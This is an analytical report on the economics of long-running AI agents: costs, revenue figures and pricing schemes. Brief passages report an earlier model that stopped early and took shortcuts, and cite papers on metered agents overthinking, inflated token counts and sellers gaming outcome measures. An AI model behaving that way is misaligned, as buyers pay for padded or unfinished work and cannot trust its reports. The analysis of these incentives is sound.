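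Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents which part to do first. Anthropic hasn't published the cost, but the run produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives a price of $50 per million for a comparable model, so the run would cost about $300,000 before counting the text the agents read. Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic's researchers formalised another well-known theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions.

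Of the four projects, only Bun went into a product, and it also had the closest supervision. Asana also supervised its test rewrite. Only the week-long browser run was strictly unsupervised, and it produced an experiment. The proof needed little supervision because software could check it completely, which isn't possible for most work.

Cursor has also tried long runs on its own products. One project replaced part of the company's code over more than three weeks, but the result still needed careful review when Lin described it. In another, "a long-running agent" made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor adopted the code. That is the best example here of useful work from a single long run, although Lin doesn't say how long the run lasted.

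### Why one long run tends to go wrong

An agent that does a whole job by itself has to keep both the overall goal and the details of its current step in one context window. Lin suggests in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that this is why long runs drift. The agent either focuses on the details and loses sight of the goal, or focuses on the goal and does the details badly. If the job is split between a planner and workers, each agent has much less to keep track of.

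Long runs are also expensive to continue, because the model has to take in the contents of its context window again at every step. On Bun, the agents reread about 104 tokens of stored text for every token they wrote. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the window. Over n steps, an agent reads roughly

500 × n² / 2 tokens

An agent would read 250 million tokens in a single run of 1,000 steps, but only 25 million in ten sessions of 100 steps each, plus the notes passed between sessions. The saving is smaller in practice because providers charge less for rereading and harnesses summarise long histories, but it is still a reason to start new sessions.

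A new agent can also catch mistakes that the old one would keep building on. Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They found serious memory errors in code that compiled without errors. During the Fermat project, one agent planned an argument around a false claim about modular functions and dropped it after another agent pointed out the mistake.

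But starting fresh has drawbacks. Carlini found that new sessions spent significant time working out where the project stood. Notes can leave out something important, such as why an earlier approach failed. And when many agents work at once, they have to combine their changes.

Splitting works worst when the steps depend on one another. At first, each of Carlini's 16 agents could fix a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes, which made 16 agents no more useful than one.

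Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of Linux and Claude's compiler handle a random selection of files. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents needed another method to find those. Prove2Me reduces dependence by storing the statement of each theorem separately from its proof, so one agent can use a theorem while another is still proving it. Because a theorem might be false, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it.

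How much of a job can be divided therefore depends partly on how well someone has prepared it. A company whose invoicing program has good tests and clear boundaries between its parts could use many more agents than one whose program has neither.

### A hundred hours of work

Suppose a job needs 100 hours of agent work. Twenty of those hours can't be divided, because each step depends on the one before, and the other 80 can be split evenly. With n workers, the elapsed time in hours is

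T = 20 + 80/n

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 80 of those hours can be divided evenly among several agents while the other 20 can't be divided. Four agents would finish in 40 hours, and twenty would finish in 20 + 80/20 = 24 hours. Going from 20 agents to 40 would save only two more hours, and no number of agents could finish in under 20. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

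The job contains more than four days of work, but no agent has to run for more than a day. The 20 hours of steps that must happen in order can also be split into sessions, such as seven of about three hours each, provided that each session ends with good notes for the next.

These figures leave out coordination and review. If reading notes and combining changes add a quarter to the divisible work, the twenty workers finish in 25 hours instead of 24, but the company pays for 120 hours of agent time instead of 100. Somebody then has to check the results. That takes ten hours at half an hour per worker's share, twice the five hours the workers took to finish the divisible part in parallel. Adding workers would not shorten the review.

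### Comparing one agent with several

None of the four projects fairly compared one agent with a fleet by giving both the same model, task and budget. Lin's failed attempt with a single agent is suggestive, but the later fleet also used a different model.

Cursor has since run a more careful experiment, but it compares fleets with other fleets. Lin gave an old and a new version of Cursor's harness the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told each to rebuild the program from scratch. Both versions ran with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit. After four hours, the fleets on the new version answered between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of test queries correctly, while those on the old version answered between 11% and 77%. All four fleets on the new version eventually reached 100%.

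The old fleet could be very active while getting little done. In a run with the model Grok 4.5, it saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new fleet, but its agents kept editing the same files. They produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Lin paused the run less than two hours in. The new fleet produced fewer than 1,000 conflicting changes in four hours. More agents and more activity can therefore mean less progress, so neither is a good measure of how much useful work a buyer gets.

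Splitting the work also lets a buyer use cheaper models for most of it:

| Models used to rebuild SQLite | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 does the work | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 does both | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 does the work | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 only | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 does both | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 only | $20,057 |

The full list of costs comes from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor graded the Opus-only and Fable-only runs informally. It isn't clear whether each of these runs used one agent or many copies of the same model, so they don't show how a lone agent would compare. Cursor sells Composer and tools for running fleets of agents, so it benefits from this result.

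*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of teamwork. An agent had to create 15 files from a made-up patient's records, and if any were missing, a second agent checked the work and sent it back once. The completion rate rose for all four models that did the work, from 44% to 78% for one and from 92% to 98% for the largest. However, these models were tiny by current standards, and the score counted only whether the files existed. The experiment also had no control group in which the first agent tried again without a checker, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself.

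### What long projects require

A company that pays for a two-week project shows demand for the result and for a system that can keep track of the goal for two weeks, but not necessarily for a single agent that runs that long. The compiler fleet, for example, worked towards one goal for two weeks in sessions that averaged three hours or less.

Some jobs are probably better done in one long run, because what the agent learns is hard to write down. An agent that has spent 15 hours looking for the cause of an occasional fault in an invoicing program may have ruled out dozens of causes, some for reasons that would take pages to explain. A new agent might waste hours rechecking those causes.

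Planners could also create demand for long runs. In Cursor's final browser design, a planner keeps taking reports from workers and setting new tasks, so it may run for as long as the project lasts. But a fleet needs few planners. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every SQLite run that Lin analysed, and over 90% in most. The planner's role can also be split across sessions, as in an earlier version of the browser harness, which started each cycle afresh to prevent drift.

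Better models may make single runs more attractive. In January, Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long tasks much better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Today's models are stronger than both. These improvements should help most with jobs that are hard to divide. But an agent that never lost focus would still take more than four days to do the 100-hour job, which twenty workers could finish in about one day.

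## What does the money spent on agents show?

A hundred hours of agent work costs roughly the same whether one agent runs for about four days or twenty agents run for five hours each. Revenue therefore shows that customers want a lot of agent work, but not how long they want each agent to run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce publish figures about their agents, but none reports revenue by length of run.

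### Revenue, run rate and contracts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, so the company wants to impress investors. But investors can sue over misleading figures in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than a press release.

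Recognised revenue is what a company has earned from products and services it has already delivered. Anthropic's was $16.956 billion for July to September, up from $11.555 billion the quarter before and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to unaudited accounts reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

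The figure in most headlines is the run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. The result was about $81 billion on 31 October, whereas a year of revenue at the third-quarter level would total about $68 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from growth in October. Anthropic warns that the run rate isn't a forecast and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

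This method greatly exaggerates spending on one-off projects. A customer who bought one project the size of the $165,000 Bun rewrite in October would have added 13 × $165,000, or about $2.1 million, to the run rate, even if they never bought another.

Signed contracts are a third measure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, puts contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet recognised at $13.8 billion on 30 September, only about two months of sales at October's pace. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who pay by usage can mostly stop when they like, so their continued spending is good evidence that they still think the work is worth the price, but weaker evidence of what they will buy next year.

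### What the customers are buying

Some sellers publish revenue for a particular agent, and others only for the whole company:

| What customers buy | Latest figure for 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help from Claude Code | Over $14 billion in June | Annualised |
| Coding help from Cursor | Over $3 billion | Annual |
| Customer service and sales work from Salesforce's Agentforce | Over $1.5 billion in the quarter to July | Annual recurring revenue |
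| General office work from Claude Cowork | No separate figure | – |
| Claude subscriptions of all kinds | $6.9 billion from January to September | Recognised |
| Claude by usage, including raw model access | $26.3 billion from January to September | Recognised |

The rows overlap, so adding up the sellers' revenue would count some money twice. Claude Code's revenue also appears in the last two rows, because some people use it through a subscription and others pay by usage. Cursor spends part of what its customers pay on models from other companies, and those companies count that money as revenue too.

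Coding is the largest agent business with a published figure. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion by June. Growth then slowed. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites estimates by TickerTrends, an outside tracking company, of $14.35 billion on 27 July and $15.12 billion on 10 August. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July, so Claude Code made up a little over a fifth. Coding as a whole must account for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue, because other companies build coding agents on its API.

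OpenAI's agent Codex had more than five million weekly users in June, according to the company's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and 虎嗅网 puts the number at 20 million in August. But 虎嗅网 says there is no public data on how many of these users become high-paying business customers. OpenAI has also merged Codex into ChatGPT, so some of the new users may already have been paying for a subscription.

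OpenAI's total revenue doesn't show whether Codex revenue rose or fell. OpenAI's president said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's total annualised revenue stayed the same for two months, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections.

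Salesforce used to publish the annual recurring revenue of Agentforce, its platform for agents that handle jobs such as customer service and sales. This figure, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, passed $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended in July. That is roughly 3% of the company's yearly revenue, estimated from the quarterly total of $11.6 billion in Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

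In December, Salesforce left Agentforce revenue out of its results, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. It instead published a count of tasks, which rose to 7.2 billion in the quarter to October from a restated 4 billion the quarter before. Revenue was still rising when Salesforce last published it, so the omission isn't clear evidence of falling demand.

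The July figure of $1.5 billion a year is $375 million a quarter, or roughly nine cents for each of the 4 billion tasks. The true figure for Agentforce could be higher, because EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) describes the count as covering other AI features too. An average price near nine cents still suggests that nearly all of these tasks are small, like looking up an order, though a few could be very long.

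There is much less evidence for back-office work. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic states in the S-1 that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September the company began merging Cowork with its chat product, which will make the revenue from office agents even harder to separate.

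Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, but they cover everything from a programmer's agent to an insurer's software that sorts emails. Some of the money doesn't pay for agents' work. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers.

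Anthropic pitches long autonomous work to investors. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic sorts AI products into three generations in its S-1: chatbots, assistants built into a single program, and "virtual collaborators" that take on a goal and work on it for a long time. But Anthropic divides its revenue only into usage charges and subscriptions, so investors can't tell how much it earns from virtual collaborators.

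### What $432 can buy

Long runs could account for a large part of the money spent on agents even if they are very rare. The published projects give a rough idea of what an hour of agent work costs. Carlini's compiler cost just under $4 per agent-hour if all 16 agents worked for the full two weeks. The Bun rewrite cost about $10 per agent-hour if all 64 agents ran throughout, and more if they didn't.

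Suppose an hour of an agent's active time costs $6. A one-minute turn then costs 10 cents, and a run with three days of active time costs $432. The invoice total would also be $432 for 4,320 one-minute turns, or for an hour's work from each of 72 agents.

Now suppose that a share s of all tasks are three-day runs and the rest are one-minute turns. The long runs' share of spending is

432s / (432s + 0.10(1 − s))

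| Three-day runs among all tasks | Their share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% |

The records of how long agents run don't show which row is closest. In Anthropic's Claude Code records, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, so three-day runs can't be more common there than in the first row. They could easily be as rare as in the last row, or absent. If they were one in 10,000, a study of typical turns would miss them, although they would bring in nearly a third of the revenue.

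A real market for long runs could also exist without visibly changing a seller's total revenue. If 100,000 customers had each bought one three-day run from Anthropic between July and September, together they would have paid $43 million, or about 0.25% of the company's revenue for the quarter.

Revenue growth is no easier to interpret, because prices and the amount of computing per task both change. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A customer who switched and kept spending the same would get about two thirds more tasks done. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so customers' use grew faster than their spending.

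Morningstar's analyst says customers are running more agents, those agents complete more steps, and consumers use more tokens for each task. These changes would raise revenue even if people gave agents no more tasks than before. Some of the extra tokens may come from longer runs, but an agent also uses more tokens if it starts five helpers or checks its answer twice.

### Large customers and heavy users

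A small number of customers provide most of the money. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. They averaged about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so customers averaged around $230.

The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue from January to September. Their share was lower in the third quarter, at 21%, so the growth doesn't depend only on them.

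A customer's high spending doesn't show that its tasks are large. One company might spend $2 million because 10,000 employees each make $200 worth of short requests a year. Another might spend as much by reselling Claude inside its own product, and a third by running a few hundred agents around the clock. Codex has a similar concentration among individual users, who can also reach high totals by running many agents in parallel.

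One comparison in the S-1 comes closer to showing what individual users spend. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the third quarter, business users of Claude who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of business users who did use Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500 a month.

At $6 an hour, $75 pays for about 12 hours of agent work. Even if these users had spent the whole amount on three-day runs, at most about one in six could have had one each month. The real share must have been far smaller, since they also used Claude for ordinary questions and documents. Cheaper models would raise the one-in-six limit, but multi-day runs are not a normal part of office work with Claude.

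The heaviest Claude Code users spend enough that they could be running agents alone for days. At $6 an hour, their $1,500 a month would buy three three-day runs, with about $200 left over. It could instead buy 250 hours of short turns, which is more than a person works in a month, so at that price some of their agents must run in parallel or while the user is away. At $10 an hour, the money would buy only 150 hours, which one agent could use up working beside its user during office hours.

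### When the bill arrives

Customers as a group have spent more after seeing their bills. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total. The figure excludes individual subscriptions because their price is fixed.

That average could hide many customers who cut back. If ten customers each spent $10,000 last year, and this year nine halve their spending while the tenth raises it to $855,000, the group's total rises from $100,000 to $900,000, a retention rate of 900%. Anthropic's growth can't come from just a few customers, because the number that spend at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. But retention could still be high if many companies decided that agents cost too much.

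Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that Claude Code gets expensive quickly if a company doesn't manage its use, and that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost. Forrester doesn't say how many have done so, and it doesn't connect the cost to long runs. The companies may instead have had too many people using an expensive model for small jobs.

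The total bill is still small for the largest American companies. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on it. A company with $10 billion in annual expenses would be paying less than $10 million, and could afford thousands of three-day runs if it wanted them.

The manager of a single team has much less to spend, and a budget cap affects long runs more than short ones. With a cap of $500 a month, a programmer could buy 5,000 one-minute turns or a single three-day run. A failed turn wastes 10 cents, while a failed three-day run uses up most of the month's budget before anyone has seen a result. The cap would discourage long runs even if the company set it only to control costs. A company that wanted long runs could approve money for a particular project, as it would for a contractor.

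Sellers also limit use. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic says in its S-1 that customers want more computing power than it can supply, and that it has changed its usage limits and may do so again. Its revenue therefore understates how much agent work customers would buy at current prices. Some of the unmet demand could be for long runs, which use a lot of computing power, but customers who reach a limit may only want more short turns.

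Card payments are a useful check on sellers' claims because they record what customers spent. Ramp, which issues company cards, uses its customers' payments to track which AI products businesses buy. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post that also uses data from the vendor CostHawk, reports that Cursor is a distant third in Ramp's figures and too small to get its own line on the spending chart. The post also puts Cursor's annual revenue at over $3 billion. Both could be true if Cursor's biggest customers pay by bank transfer or don't use Ramp.

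Card data has an even larger gap for Anthropic. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a company that buys Claude this way may see only a payment to its cloud provider. Even a payment directly to Anthropic shows just the date and the amount.

Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents for other companies, charges 8 cents for each hour a session is active, on top of the charge for tokens, so Anthropic must have records of running time for at least those sessions. It could publish how much of the service's revenue comes from sessions with more than 24 active hours, without naming any customer.

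Customers may leave a model provider for reasons unrelated to how long agents run. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### What laboratories spend on themselves

AI companies' own staff use agents far more heavily than these customers do. OpenAI's top researchers, who don't pay for their use, run up as much as $23,000 a day. At that rate, they would use $1,500 worth in under two hours. The gap is very large, even though this compares the most extreme users at one company with a broader group of heavy users among another company's customers.

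A laboratory also benefits from long runs in ways a customer doesn't. Anthropic's compiler and its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tested its models and brought good publicity, so they could be worth the cost to Anthropic even if nobody needed another compiler. These projects are evidence of what agents can do and what laboratories find useful, but not evidence that an invoicing company would pay the same price for a comparable run.

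Some of the laboratories' projects would be quite cheap to buy, however. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. According to Sacra, they used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the price of output from Fable 5.1, an outside customer would have paid about $10,500, or $11 per agent. Many drug companies could afford that every day. The money would pay for many agents, though, and these averaged only about 220,000 tokens each, so most of them probably were idle for much of the 21 hours or finished long before the end.

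## What do different ways of charging for agents reward?

Sellers charge by result mainly for customer-service conversations that last a few minutes. For longer work, they more often charge by the token or by the hour. The buyer then pays whether or not the agent succeeds, and so has a reason to stop a run that is going badly.

### Five kinds of price

The most familiar price is a monthly fee per seat, meaning for each person who may use the software. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a $125 seat that gives an employee unmetered use of the company's sales or service agents. Model providers mostly charge per token. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

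Some sellers charge for running time. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, charges $0.0083 a second, or about $30 an hour, for an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Anthropic's fee for Managed Agents is far lower, at 8 cents an hour, because customers pay for tokens separately. Neither company charges for time the agent spends idle.

Salesforce also sells agents at $2 per conversation or 10 cents per action, such as updating a customer's record. Lastly, a seller can charge per outcome, which Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* defines as charging only when the agent completes a set task or achieves a result specified in the contract. Fin, a customer-service agent, costs $49 a month for the first 50 outcomes and 99 cents for each one after that.

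### The bill for a sixty-hour job

Suppose the invoicing company wants an agent to rewrite one part of its program, which takes 60 hours of active time. The table uses published rates where they exist:

| Charge | Published rate | Assumption | Bill if the agent succeeds | Bill if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per seat | $125 a month | The plan allows a job like this | $125 | $125 |
| Per token | $4 per million read, $20 per million written | The agent uses $6 of tokens an hour | $360 | $360 |
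| Per hour | $0.0083 a second | The rate for investigating faults also applies to coding | $1,793 | $1,793 |
| Per action | 10 cents | The agent takes 100 actions an hour | $600 | $600 |
| Per outcome | None for a job this size | $1,500 for a working program | $1,500 | $0 |

The token bill is the least certain cost. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session uses 50 cents of tokens, and at that rate the whole job would cost $30. The earlier figure of $6 an hour, which is in line with the compiler and the Bun rewrite, is more realistic for an agent that works without a break. At $6 an hour, the job costs more than the $150 to $250 that Anthropic says companies spend per developer on Claude Code in an average month.

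Only outcome pricing shifts any of the cost of failure to the seller, and it shifts only the fee. If the agent corrupts the invoices, the company keeps its $1,500 but has to repair them itself, unless the contract or the law makes the seller pay.

### What the seller earns from another hour

Let c be what an hour of the agent's work costs the seller, h the number of hours, and q(h) the chance that the agent has succeeded after h hours.

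| Charge | Seller's profit on one job | If the agent works an hour longer | What the buyer will try to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat fee F | F − ch | The seller loses c | The number of seats |
| Price p per hour, or the same in tokens | (p − c)h | The seller gains p − c | The size of the job and the total bill |
| Price a for each of n actions | an − ch | The seller gains only if the agent takes enough extra actions | The number of actions |
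| Outcome price P | Pq(h) − ch | The seller gains only if success becomes likely enough | What counts as an outcome, and how many it pays for |

A seller that charges per seat makes the most money when customers hardly use the agent. If each hour costs the seller $6, it loses money on a $125 seat after about 21 hours, and it would lose $235 on the sixty-hour job. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that a subscription can reward accepting lower quality to cut costs.

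GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same, and that it had been covering much of the difference. Since 1 June, a $19 business seat has included $19 of use at token prices, and the customer chooses whether to pay for more or stop there. At $6 an hour, the included amount covers just over three hours a month.

Metering has the opposite effect, because the seller profits from every extra hour, useful or not. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, argue that an agent paid per token has an incentive to overthink simple problems. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider could charge more for the same text by reporting it as a larger number of shorter tokens. Neither paper is evidence that sellers act on these incentives. The formula also covers only one job, and a seller that wastes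 its customers' money may lose their future business. Anthropic's 40% cut in the cost of a task with Opus 5.5, for example, brings in less from each task but may help it keep customers.

A buyer who pays by the hour has to monitor the work. AWS's *Pricing and billing* advises customers of its security-testing agent to test only the parts of a website they need, watch the logs, and stop a run that goes off track. They still pay for the hours used before they stopped the run.

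Hourly prices also reward total work, which needn't come from one long run. AWS charges $50 an hour for security testing. In its example, a test finishes in four hours but costs $1,200 because tasks running side by side add up to 24 hours. Anthropic's discounts even favour short, separate requests. Customers who send requests in bulk and can wait for the answers pay half price, but Managed Agents sessions don't qualify.

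Recent price cuts have reduced the extra cost of long runs. The newest Fable and Opus models cost 20% less per token than the ones they replaced, and the price of rereading stored text has fallen much further. In August, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) listed that price as $1 per million tokens for Fable 5, and it is now 20 cents for Fable 5.2. In the earlier example, a single run of 1,000 steps read 225 million more tokens than ten shorter sessions. If nearly all of that is stored text, the extra cost of the single run has dropped from $225 to $45.

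### When a seller paid by result gives up

A seller that charges per outcome has to decide how long a struggling agent should keep trying. After h hours, a little more time dh raises the chance of success by q′(h)dh. That is worth Pq′(h)dh to the seller and costs c dh, so continuing pays as long as

q′(h)P > c

Suppose the rewrite costs the seller $6 an hour, or $60 for every ten hours, and the chance of success rises like this:

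| Hours worked | Chance of success | Expected income added by the last ten hours, at a price of $480 | The same, at a price of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | 20% | $96 | $300 |
| 30 | 45% | $120 | $375 |
| 40 | 60% | $72 | $225 |
| 50 | 70% | $48 | $150 |
| 60 | 75% | $24 | $75 |
| 70 | 77% | $10 | $30 |

Outcome pricing rewards a seller for continuing only while the extra work adds more expected revenue than it costs. At $480 per success, a 60-hour run would break even on average, because it costs $360 and has a three-in-four chance of success. But the seller would stop at 40 hours, because the next ten would cost $60 and add only $48 in expected revenue. The buyer would have to offer more than $1,200 to get 60 hours of work, and more than $3,000 to get 70.

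The rule can be misleading at the start of a job. The first ten hours add nothing to the chance of success, so a seller who looked only at the next hour would never begin. Sreenivas and Larson call this early stretch "burn-in" and show that the payment must also be high enough to cover its cost.

The calculation changes if the seller can test during the run whether the program works yet. Out of 100 such jobs, 30 are still unfinished after 50 hours, and five of those will succeed in the next ten. A seller whose tests are still failing at 50 hours therefore has a one-in-six chance of success if it works those ten hours. Even at the lower price of $480, that chance is worth an expected $80. At that price, a seller would work for up to 60 hours with tests, but only 40 without them. Outcome pricing therefore rewards persistence much more in programming than in work that nobody can check until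 the end.

The seller can also save money by using a weaker model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a buyer who pays per success and leaves after the first one. In the test results it uses, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt. If attempts are independent, a success from Opus costs nearly three times as much on average. A seller paid by result would therefore rather make repeated attempts with the weaker model, provided the buyer is willing to wait. The paper proposes basing payment on how strongly the whole record of successes and failures suggests that the seller used the better model.

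### "Elastic pricing" for agents that run for years

AWS has announced a different way to charge for agents that run for very long periods. In September, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's AI chief, Matt Wood, expected agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years". Wood said AWS and OpenAI were building agents with "elastic pricing" and a very low marginal cost, and that customers would pay only when they used them, but he gave no rates.

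An agent priced this way would probably spend most of those years idle. At AWS's current rate for investigating faults, an agent that worked nonstop for a year would cost about $262,000. In AWS's example, a small team runs ten eight-minute investigations a month, which comes to $478 a year. The agent that bought parts over three weeks worked for 40 minutes, which would cost $20 at the same rate.

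Wood also said AWS sees a move away from one large, general-purpose agent towards smaller, specialised ones. A company might have one for each employee, customer or transaction. Wood was describing what AWS plans to sell, so this is weak evidence of what customers want. But even AWS, which advertises agents that run for years, doesn't seem to expect them to work continuously.

### What counts as a success

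Fin charges for a conversation if the customer says the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Fin counts the problem as solved. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help, and charges nothing if its last message was a question that the customer never answered. But if a customer gives up in frustration, the conversation still counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to a person.

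Its competitor Zendesk waits longer. Under rules introduced in May 2026, it waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to check the conversation, and charges only if the model classifies the request as resolved. This should prevent charges for some conversations in which the customer gave up, although Zendesk earns money each time a conversation passes its check.

Disputes often start when the seller counts a user's silence as success. In a 2024 discussion under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer complained that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in a month, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. The customer expected to pay over $10,000 more a year for a bot that hadn't changed, and wanted a resolution to count only if the user clicked to confirm it. Zendesk now shows administrators how it classified each conversation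 and why.

*Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* (The Pricing Conundrum) finds that the definitions of an outcome at Zendesk, Salesforce and the marketing-software company HubSpot can favour the seller and be hard to verify. *Software’s Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025) warns that buyers may underreport the value they received and sellers may game the measurements.

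These problems would be worse for the sixty-hour rewrite. A company with thousands of 99-cent outcomes can check a sample and negotiate a discount if 5% are false. With one $1,500 outcome, the whole fee depends on a judgement about whether the program is finished. If the program only has to pass the existing tests, the buyer may get one that fails in ways nobody tested. If the buyer decides when the program is finished, it could keep adding requirements, and the seller would have to keep working for nothing.

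### Which schemes are spreading

Unmetered seats became less common for coding agents in 2026, as GitHub's change shows, but companies kept charging by the seat. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) surveyed the published prices of leading AI companies and cloud platforms. Of the AI company entries with public prices, 55% were subscriptions with a usage quota, or 45% to 61% depending on how borderline cases are classified. Newer pricing schemes rarely replaced seats. However, 23 of the 52 AI company entries had no public price, so the results would miss any outcome contracts among them.

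Outcome pricing is becoming more common, according to Everest Group's *Salesforce built the foundation, Fin brings the intelligence*. Salesforce, which agreed this year to buy Fin, already sells its own customer-service agents and charges $2 for each problem they resolve. But Bain describes outcome pricing outside customer support as a set of individual bets. For example, Riskified guarantees online payments against fraud claims in return for a percentage of approved orders, and HighRadius is testing outcome-linked prices for software that collects unpaid invoices.

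Charging for results could spread further if results become easier to measure. In *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) expect AI to make it harder at first for clients to judge what consultants do for their fees, and later to help measure the outcomes. *Teaming Up with AI* suggests that if a few providers come to dominate, only buyers with enough market power may be able to negotiate such terms.

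### Does outcome pricing favour autonomous agents?

There is a good argument that sellers have more reason to build agents that can work alone if they earn nothing when a person has to take over. Zendesk, for example, doesn't charge for a conversation that a human agent has to finish.

But these agents work alone for only minutes. At $6 an hour, Fin's 99-cent fee would pay for less than ten minutes of an agent's time. Another minute costs 10 cents, so under the stopping rule the agent should continue only if that minute raises the chance of a billable outcome by more than ten percentage points. This pricing rewards an agent that answers quickly or gives up.

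Fin's pricing has also moved away from requiring full autonomy. Intercom, the company behind Fin, originally charged only if no person was involved. In March it announced in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that it would also charge when the agent completes a set procedure and hands over to a person as planned. Intercom explained that customers' own policies often require this for matters such as billing problems and disputed transactions. It started charging for supervised work because it found that customers valued that too.

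Sellers of longer autonomous work mostly charge in other ways. One of AWS's example security tests runs for nine and a half hours, and the customer pays for every hour of work, whatever the agents find. Copilot users pay by the token for a coding session of several hours, even if they throw the code away.

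## What does it cost to check an agent's work?

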